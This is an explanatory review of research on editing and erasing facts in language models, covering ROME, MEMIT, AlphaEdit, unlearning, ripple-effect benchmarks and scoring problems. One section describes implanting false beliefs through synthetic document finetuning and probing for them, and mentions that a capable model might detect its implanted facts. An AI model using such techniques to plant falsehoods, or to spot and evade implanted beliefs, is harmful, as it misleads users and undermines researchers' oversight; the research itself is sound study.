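Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation does help if it identifies the right step. Methods such as causal tracing look for components that affect the final output, so they may favour those that extract an answer, and editing these may leave the underlying information in place. Guo and colleagues instead targeted the MLP layers that look up the fact.

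They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their main dataset lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to assign new sports to 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a similar number of parameters chosen by causal tracing and, separately, the whole model.

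The difference appeared when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. Models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more often, beating the other localisation methods by more than 40%. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

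Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, which often did no better in Guo and colleagues' tests than updating the whole model. They disagree about localisation in general, partly because they measured success differently. Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether an edit changed the answer, which is possible at almost any middle layer, while Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer could return. Guo and colleagues also chose one set of layers for all the athletes, so they did not show that locating each fact separately would help.

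Editing at the lookup layers also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact, but retraining brought back none of those facts under any method. When the researchers reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods performed about equally. The evidence on relearning therefore comes from only one task, with three possible original answers.

A newer experiment, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), controlled where facts were stored, so the researchers didn't have to guess. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of most of the model's weights. The researchers then tried to erase some of the details. They ranked the weights by how each method changed them, and the method's precision score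 is the chance that a weight holding the targeted information ranks above one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the true locations scored 0.915, and models edited with it leaked the fewest addresses after they were retrained on other people's details.

Erasure can therefore be more robust when someone knows exactly which weights to target. The test disadvantages methods descended from ROME, though. Boglioni and colleagues included one of these, AlphaEdit, but took its layers from earlier work instead of tracing their own models, and no choice of layers could isolate weights scattered at random. Knowing the locations also protected phone numbers and driver's licences from leaks no better than the best existing method did. Ordinary training may not confine a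 fact to a small set of weights either.

### How researchers choose layers in 2026

Many editing papers still use causal tracing to choose layers, usually by averaging over facts. The fact-by-fact results don't rule out this use. *Moir* (2026) selects the run of adjacent layers with the largest total effect in each model. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules instead of single facts. It finds that effects peak in early layers for formulas and verbal descriptions and in middle layers for worked instances, and it edits each form in the corresponding layers.

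Other papers check the choice of layers by editing. *Circuit-Diff* uses tracing to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also compares eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 CounterFact records. Park and Jo choose layers by edit success alone, because the best range overlapped with the tracing peak but did not match it.

The choice of layers may matter less for methods that learn how to edit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing layers for a trained editor on Gemma3, a model that processes images as well as text. Reliability was 95.2% with layers chosen by tracing, 94.8% with the last three layers, and 96.0% with layers chosen separately for each input. On a harder generalisation test, the scores were 75.0%, 70.9% and 76.3% respectively. Tracing did better than using the last three layers on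 that test, but it scored lowest of the three on the corresponding test of side effects.

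## Whether a model draws the consequences of an edited fact, 2023 to 2025

Suppose a ROME edit changes the location a model recalls for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. If the model had fully incorporated the new fact, many of its other answers would change too. It would place the tower in France, name the Seine as the river through its city, and list it among towers in Paris instead of Seattle landmarks. Its answer for the tower's height, 605 feet, should stay the same.

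The CounterFact scores cover few of an edit's consequences. Meng and colleagues had already found that an edit does not carry over to the reversed statement, which starts from the city. From 2023, researchers built benchmarks to test these consequences directly.

### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits based on Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. Half are recent facts that older models could not have learned, and half are false facts made by replacing the object of a true fact with another of the same type. Hand-written rules for 54 relations determine what should follow from each edit. For example, if an edit changes who someone's mother is, their siblings, aunts and uncles should change too.

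The table applies four of the tests to the Space Needle edit. The scores are for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the whole benchmark.

| Test | What the edited model should answer | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The Space Needle is in France | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Combination with a fact about the new object | The river through the Space Needle's city is the Seine | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
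| Combination with a fact about another subject | The tower built for the 1962 World's Fair is in Paris | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | The Space Needle is still 605 feet tall | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

RippleEdits also tests whether an edit holds when the subject is called by another name. Edited models handled this well, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. A sixth test covers relations that can have several objects. For example, adding a brother to the musician Prince's list of siblings should not remove his sister Tyka Nelson from it.

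The most surprising scores are for specificity. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered little more than a third of the questions about the same subject's other properties. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so an unedited model would score 100%. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts cannot detect this damage because they are about other subjects.

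Edits to well-known subjects produced fewer of the correct logical consequences. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts about a popular subject, so more of them have to change.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. Averaged over the benchmark, it beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. LLaMA could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in its prompt, so weak reasoning alone does not explain its failures after an edit.

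Failed edits usually changed the related answer. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model kept the old answer in 20.5% of cases, wrote something like "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5%.

### Questions that take several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of facts. In one example, an edit makes the engineer James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The edits change the correct answer from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing, because WALL-E's creator is now Watt, whose employer was the University of Glasgow.

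The benchmark has 9,218 chains with false facts and 1,868 with real changes, such as a new head of government. Each chain has two to four steps. The researchers kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall each unedited fact separately, and ran their experiments with false facts on 3,000 of them. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly.

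The table shows the results for GPT-J on the false facts, with each chain edited separately. In the last column, the prompt encouraged the model to write out its intermediate steps.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
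| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited model's 40.5% is measured against the original answers, while the other rows are measured against the new ones. The drop to 7.4% therefore means that GPT-J combined edited facts far less often than facts from pretraining, not that ROME destroyed its ability to combine facts. Part of the 40.5% may also come from answers the model had memorised whole.

On the real changes, ROME inserted every edit successfully, but GPT-J then answered only 0.3% of the multi-step questions correctly, or 11.3% when it wrote out its steps. With written steps, MEND reached 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be particularly good at editing certain relations, such as who is head of state.

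ROME may fail because its key comes from the subject's name. If the edited fact is the second step of a question, the name never appears in the prompt, and the model has to work out the subject internally, perhaps after the computation has passed the edited layer. Writing out the steps puts the name into the text, which would explain why doing so helped ROME. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests this directly on GPT-J, with 240 two-step questions that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it second. It also varies the edited layer and adds redundant edits.

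Zhong and colleagues proposed an alternative, MeLLo, that does not change the model's weights. It stores each new fact as a sentence and prompts the model to split a question into smaller ones. After each tentative answer, it retrieves the most relevant stored sentence, and the model revises the answer if the two conflict. With GPT-J, MeLLo scored 38.9% on the false facts and 85.9% on the real changes. When the memory held the edits for all 3,000 chains, the score on the false facts fell to 14.2%, partly because MeLLo must retrieve the right sentence at every step. In 2024, the researchers corrected this set of 3,000 because some of its edits conflicted with each other.

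Two 2026 papers continue the work on ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* optimises an edit jointly with the facts around it. Baser and colleagues try to predict ripple effects from how strongly a model's representations of different facts are entangled.

### Consequences that nobody can specify

Both benchmarks assume that each edit has a known set of correct consequences. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often false. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new.

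One difficulty is that a new fact may fit many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. No rule settles what probability an edited model should then assign to Obama being American. Simple edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible new addresses and little reason to prefer one.

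Another difficulty is that edits lack context. Hase and colleagues use an edit that puts the Space Needle in London. Neither that edit nor the Paris version specifies whether the tower was moved or always stood in the new city. If it always stood in Paris, the 1962 World's Fair may have taken place there too, or Seattle may have had a different tower. People would settle this by asking who made the claim and on what evidence, but an editing method receives only a prompt and a new answer.

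An edited fact may clearly make another claim more or less likely, but the size of the change can be unclear. For example, learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. The right change also depends on what else the model takes to be true, and benchmarks do not check this.

Hase and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the correct probability of every related fact after an edit, and the edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. The setting is artificial, but uncertainty about what follows from an edit cannot explain these failures.

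The real changes in MQuAKE also have definite consequences. When the UK gets a new prime minister, for example, the question of who is married to the prime minister has only one right answer. ROME's score of 0.3% on those questions is therefore stronger evidence of failure than low scores on invented facts with debatable implications.

### Real mistakes and realistic scoring

The usual benchmarks for editing do not check that the model was mistaken before the edit, although researchers often present editing as a way to correct mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that an unedited Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three common datasets.

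Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, contains only verified mistakes. They turned Wikidata triples on 26 topics into questions, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and kept the questions each model got wrong. This gave more than 12,000 mistakes per model, from which they sampled about 2,000. Every model therefore starts at 0% accuracy, and any correct answer after editing comes from the edit.

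The fine-tuning method FT-M had scored almost 100% on the older datasets, but on HalluEditBench it corrected only about 60% of the mistakes of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEMIT's scores dropped similarly. ROME generally did better than both, but the two most effective methods left the original weights unchanged. One puts the correct fact in the prompt, and the other, GRACE, looks up stored corrections while the model runs.

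Despite GRACE's high score, models edited with it did worse than before on rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions about the same facts. Only the prompt improved these answers by more than a little.

Huang and colleagues also asked questions that required up to six steps. For example, a model edited to say that OpenAI's chief scientist is Jakub Pachocki and not Ilya Sutskever should also change its answer for the chief scientist's country of birth from Russia to Poland. Most weight edits left models scoring below their unedited versions. However, the unedited models got some of these questions right while getting the underlying fact wrong. The researchers suspect that these models had memorised the final answers, in which case their baseline scores do not measure reasoning.

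Scoring methods can inflate success even when the edits and data stay the same. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied each edit separately to a fresh copy of a model, then scored it with both the usual procedure in editing papers and one closer to real use. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answered the edited question correctly.

| Method | zsRE, usual | zsRE, realistic | CounterFact, usual | CounterFact, realistic | QAEdit, usual | QAEdit, realistic |
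|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.2 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| MEND | 96.7 | 28.8 | 99.7 | 47.8 | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 74.1 | 99.6 | 83.6 | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 | 68.5 | 99.7 | 79.7 | 92.9 | 55.2 |

Each edit had its own copy of the model, so interference between edits cannot explain the gap. The usual procedure also hides differences between datasets. ROME's scores on zsRE and QAEdit, a question-answering dataset, are within a point of each other under the usual procedure but 15.6 points apart under the realistic one. On reworded QAEdit questions, ROME's score fell from 74.4% to 41.1%. Some failures on multi-step questions may therefore occur because the edit does not reliably produce the new answer in ordinary use, a problem the benchmarks understate.

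### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, went beyond questions with a single right answer. They measured how far an implanted fact behaves like one that a model learned in pretraining, which they call belief depth. It has three parts:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly.
- **Robustness** is whether the model sticks to the fact when it reasons for longer or when someone argues against it.
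- **Internal representation** is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

"Belief" here means this behaviour and these activations, and the measurements do not depend on whether a model has beliefs the way people do.

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description included background, supporting reasoning and likely implications, which removed some of the ambiguity that Hase and colleagues had pointed out. For example, a description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law could specify whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.

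The researchers implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Facts | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
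| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane and seals its own cracks | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

The egregious class also includes the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). The classes are rough, since a wrong oven temperature is surely less absurd than the claim, in the same class, that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. The probability that the unedited model gave to a false answer predicted how well the model would adopt it better than its class did.

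### Three ways to implant the cake fact

Prompting puts the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. Claude wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.

The study tests weight editing with AlphaEdit, a method based on ROME and MEMIT and designed to leave other stored facts unchanged. For the cake fact, AlphaEdit's input is a statement about the best baking temperature, with 350°F as the old object and 450°F as the new one.

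Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on many generated documents that presuppose the fact. For each fact, another language model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with specific ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and revised them once. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The documents averaged about 500 tokens each, so each fact required about 20 million tokens of generated text, which cost roughly $80. A ROME edit requires one sentence and takes a few seconds.

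Training on the documents alone made the model bring up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. One model, trained on false trial results for a drug called Relyvrio, mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. The web pages reduced this problem, as did a short tag at the start of each document, which the model was given but not trained to predict. The researchers think the model learned to bring up the fact when the tag was present, while still learning the content. The final models still mentioned their implanted facts somewhat more often than the original model did.

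### Whether the model uses the fact

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with three kinds of request that never state the implanted fact. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe. They also asked about safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries. The most indirect request was to roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

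Prompted and document-trained models both used their implanted facts widely, though they used egregiously false ones less in practical tasks. The AlphaEdit models mostly did not use theirs. For example, one implanted fact was that traders unconsciously choose prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the document-trained model recommended them and cited the invented research behind the Fibonacci claim. The AlphaEdit model weighed the arguments on both sides without mentioning the research.

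This comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it accepts only single-sentence facts with a subject, an old object and a new one. The researchers had to split each description into separate claims and have Claude rephrase them. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model cannot connect it to the rest of the story. Adding the missing context before the subject's last token makes the key noisier, because AlphaEdit, like ROME, takes its key at that token. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

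The result is therefore strong evidence that AlphaEdit is poor at implanting a detailed story, but weaker evidence about single facts. RippleEdits and MQuAKE already show that single-fact edits made with ROME and MEMIT generalise poorly.

Document training has a different kind of advantage, because the documents can spell out implications that an edited model would have to infer. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of the original description, the model answered direct questions about the fact almost as well but used it much less in indirect tasks. Some of the apparent reasoning from the implanted fact may therefore reflect how many contexts the training text covered.

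### Whether the fact survives a challenge

To test the robustness of the implanted fact, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the fact. In a third test, Claude argued against the fact for four turns of conversation.

Prompted models often stopped asserting the fact under this pressure. After the warning about false training, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both said, correctly, that the Kansas amendment had failed. The document-trained model still said that it had passed, by 52% to 48%. In debate, document-trained models often defended their claims with details from the invented descriptions.

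False facts that contradict basic knowledge were much less robust. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers showed document-trained models both the true and the false description and asked which was more likely, the models mostly rejected these false facts.

The cake fact belongs to this class, but it held up in at least one published example. The researchers implanted it in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Across six implanted facts, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. Models switched between the implanted fact and the true one partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. This may be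 because their training had not taught them to check what they already treat as true, so models with different training could behave differently.

Document training also worked when the researchers added a notice to each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something untrue. The notice weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. By contrast, when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend the fact was true, it no longer asserted the fact once they removed the instructions.

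Detailed evidence was a more effective challenge than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true description, document-trained models became much less likely to give the false answer, which makes the method less dependable for a model that can search the web. An unmodified model moved about as far towards a false claim when the search results supported it, so the change does not show that the document-trained models disbelieved the false fact before the search.

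### What the probes found

For the internal measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe, like the one Marks and Tegmark had used, on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to the implanted facts. For the cake fact, they ran the probe on the model's activations after a multiple-choice question answered with 450°F, and again after the same question answered with 350°F. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

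Facts introduced by prompting or document training passed this test in most cases, though the most egregious facts again failed. But the prompted models had abandoned many of the same facts when challenged, so passing is weak evidence of how firmly a model will hold to a fact. The probe may partly detect whether an answer matches the one the model would give in that context.

The adversarial probe is stricter because the researchers trained it to expose implanted falsehoods. They used document training to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a linear probe on the other 59 to separate true statements from false ones, then tested it on the topic left out. If such a probe cannot pick out an implanted falsehood, the activations for that falsehood resemble those for a true statement,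 at least as far as a linear classifier can detect at the layer tested.

The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all five about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

A probe can separate an implanted fact from genuine knowledge without detecting that the model disbelieves it. The generated documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the model may have stored the facts with a trace of that style. When the researchers broke one adversarial probe down into interpretable features, some concerned false statements, such as conspiracy theories, while others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or conventional, which isn't necessarily related to truth.

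The researchers included the 20 true implants to limit this problem. These came from the same kind of generated documents, so a probe that only detected synthetic training would wrongly label them false. When the researchers left them out, the probe caught more of the false facts about events before the cutoff, which confirms that document training leaves traces unrelated to truth. Slocum and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model that knew about the technique might use such traces to identify its implanted facts.

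## Whether edits survive further edits and further training, 2022 to 2026

The ROME results came from changing one fact in a fresh copy of a model and testing that copy immediately. Someone maintaining a model in use would want to correct thousands of facts over time and would often fine-tune the model for new tasks, and both can undo earlier edits.

### MEMIT: writing many facts at once

Applying ROME repeatedly works only for short lists of facts. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that ROME did well on GPT-J for 10 CounterFact edits and began to degrade at 32. Their method, MEMIT, calculates a batch of edits together and spreads them over several layers.

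Within one layer, MEMIT treats the matrix *W* as the same kind of memory that ROME does. Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. ROME forces one new pair to be exact. MEMIT instead minimises the errors on the old and new pairs together:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{W}(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}) = V_0K_0^{\top} + V_1K_1^{\top}$$

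Writing $\hat{W}$ as $W + \Delta$ and subtracting the equation for the old matrix, as in ROME's derivation, leaves

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

Each column of *R* is the difference between the value required for a new fact and the value the matrix currently returns. $C_0$ is $K_0K_0^{\top}$, the matrix *C* in ROME's formula, but the researchers now multiply their estimate of it by a constant, typically 15,000, which sets the weight of old facts relative to new ones.

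In the two-dimensional example used earlier for ROME, the edit had to move the output for the key (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (0, 2). ROME moves it the whole way, with a total squared error of 1.6 on the old keys. MEMIT's formula moves it only five ninths of the way, to about (0.44, 1.56), but the error on the old keys is just 0.49. The experiments showed the same trade-off for small numbers of edits, where ROME generalised better to paraphrases and MEMIT was slightly more specific.

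To spread the edits over layers, MEMIT first finds a target vector $z_i$ for each fact by gradient descent. If $z_i$ replaced the residual stream at the subject's last token after the last edited layer, *L*, the model would give the new object. MEMIT then updates the layers from lowest to highest. In layer *l*, it asks the matrix to add

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

where $h_i^L$ is the current residual stream after layer *L*. In GPT-J, where causal tracing had pointed to layers 3 to 8, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after each update, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to all later ones. The researchers spread the edits because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make editing more robust.

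After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT passed 98.9% of efficacy tests, 88.6% of paraphrase tests and 73.7% of neighbourhood tests. The unedited model passed 83.5% of the neighbourhood tests. ROME, applied one fact at a time, scored about 50% on all three, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning changed 99.4% of the answers but made the model's writing extremely repetitive. Computing the MEMIT edits took about seven and a half hours.

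MEMIT calculated all 10,000 edits together from the original weights. Correcting facts as they change is harder because each update starts from weights that earlier edits have altered.

### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made one edit after another to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts. No set repeated a subject, so no edit contradicted an earlier one. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether new edits still worked, whether the model still gave the earlier edited answers, and how well it did on four standard language tasks, such as judging a sentence's sentiment.

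Repeated ROME edits damaged the model in two phases. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, its answers about neighbouring subjects got worse and its task scores drifted down. Then, after anywhere from about 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all the earlier edits and the ability to do the tasks, and new edits stopped working.

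Gupta and colleagues call an edit that breaks the model a disabling edit. The same edits also broke models that had not been edited before, so earlier edits could not have been the cause. On average, disabling edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did.

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. When the researchers used it to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the sudden phase began after about 1,400 edits, and the model forgot only about a third as many edited facts. The MEMIT edits that triggered the collapse did not cause it when applied first. Gupta and colleagues attribute the forgetting to each edit moving a layer further from its original weights, until the other layers can no longer use its output.

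### A fault in ROME's code

ROME's sudden collapses turned out to come from a programming inconsistency. In the published formula, the key $k_*$ is always the average over several random prefixes. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code used this average in some places and $k^o$, the key for the prompt without a prefix, in others:

$$\Delta_{code} = \frac{(v_* - Wk^o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k^o}$$

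The denominator in the correct formula is always positive because it combines a key with itself, but the code combines two different keys, so its denominator can come close to zero. In the two-dimensional example, the correct denominator is 1.25. If the key without a prefix were (1, −0.2), the code's denominator would be 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing by such a small number would produce a very large update.

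Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapses. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the corrected version passed 97.9% of efficacy tests and 96.2% of paraphrase tests, compared with 62.4% and 59.1% for the original code. The same fault probably contributed to ROME's poor result at 10,000 edits in the MEMIT comparison.

The corrected version still damaged the model gradually. It passed 80.6% of neighbourhood tests when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, but only 59.5% after 5,000 edits to one copy. Gupta and colleagues also report that the updates kept growing and that performance on other tasks still declined, which they regard as an inherent limit of ROME.

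Some facts also remain hard to edit. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) applied a similar correction to the facts that had caused collapses. The models no longer collapsed but mostly failed to give the new answers, because for these facts the key without a prefix is very different from the averaged key. Adding a random prefix to the test prompts raised efficacy to 100%, but paraphrase generalisation was only 16.9% on GPT-2 XL and 32.9% on GPT-J.

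### Distortion of related facts

Drift explains why damage grows with the number of edits, but not why some edits do more damage than others. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* by training a two-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. They arranged 2,048 entities in a ring, like the months of the year. Each fact specified which entity stood one to four places before or after another. The same entities also formed two other rings, in different random orders.

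Before editing, the model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts in each ring. Its activations for the entities also formed rings, so it had learned the overall order as well as the separate facts.

The researchers then used ROME to replace a correct neighbour with a wrong one. If the wrong entity stood one place away from the correct one, accuracy on another ring, which the edit did not concern, fell by about 2 percentage points. At two places it fell by 67 points, and at four places by 75. To measure the distortion, they calculated the distance between the activations of every pair of entities before the edit ($D$) and after it ($D_*$):

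$$R(D_*) = \frac{\|D_* - D\|}{\|D\|}$$

On that ring, the distortion score rose from 1.8 for the smallest displacement to 27.3 for the largest. Even edits that corrected real mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average, and the distortion score explained about 90% of the variation in that loss.

A two-layer model has little room to change one fact without affecting others, so a single edit to a large model is unlikely to cause losses this large. But the same pattern did appear in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the calendar, such as that eight months after January is August instead of September. When the false answers were off by two or three months instead of one, the ring that the months form in the model's activations became more distorted, and the model's score on a general exam fell further, though gradually. These results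 suggest that the damage depends on how far an edit moves a fact within a structure the model has learned, as well as on the number of edits.

### AlphaEdit: avoiding the directions that old facts use

ROME and MEMIT both limit the damage to old facts without ruling it out. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule it out by restricting every update to directions that the stored keys do not use. For this they need a projection matrix *P* such that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ for any update $\Delta$. It follows that

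$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and every stored key returns the same value as before.

To build *P*, the researchers estimate $K_0K_0^{\top}$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and calculate its eigenvectors. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero is a direction in which the stored keys have almost no component. The researchers keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01, make them the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$, and set $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$. They calculate *P* once per model and reuse it for all later edits.

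Within the remaining directions, AlphaEdit fits the new facts while keeping the update small and protecting the keys of earlier edits, $K_p$. The solution differs only slightly from the version of MEMIT for successive edits:

$$\Delta_{AlphaEdit} = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{MEMIT} = RK_1^{\top}\,(K_pK_p^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top} + C_0)^{-1}$$

Suppose that keys have two numbers, that the old matrix returns every key unchanged, and that all stored keys lie along (1, 0). *P* then keeps only the second coordinate. To move the output for (1, 1) towards (0, 2), AlphaEdit produces

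$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The stored key (1, 0) still returns exactly (1, 0). The new key returns (0.5, 1.5), halfway to the target, because the identity matrix *I* in the formula makes the update smaller. If the stored keys used both directions, as in the ROME example, *P* would be zero and no edit would be possible. The method relies on real layers having thousands of dimensions, many of them nearly unused.

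Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each model in successive batches of 100.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B, unedited** | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| **GPT-J, unedited** | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
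| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT on Llama 3 in all three tests, but on GPT-J it mainly improved specificity. On six general language tasks, Llama 3 kept its original performance through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. With the other methods, its scores were approaching zero by 2,000 edits.

Even so, Llama 3's neighbourhood score fell by more than 20 points. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers only the keys in the Wikipedia sample, and it is approximate because the eigenvalues are small but not zero. A neighbouring subject's key can still overlap with an edited subject's key in the directions that AlphaEdit treats as free to change.

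### Later tests of AlphaEdit

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiment and obtained nearly the same efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores on all three original models. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, scoring 99.8% on efficacy and 80.0% on neighbouring subjects.

On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy was only 45.3%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma 2 rescales an MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which alters the size of the calculated change. They also report a failure on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to 50% on every CounterFact test. That suggests a problem with testing the model, so the result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

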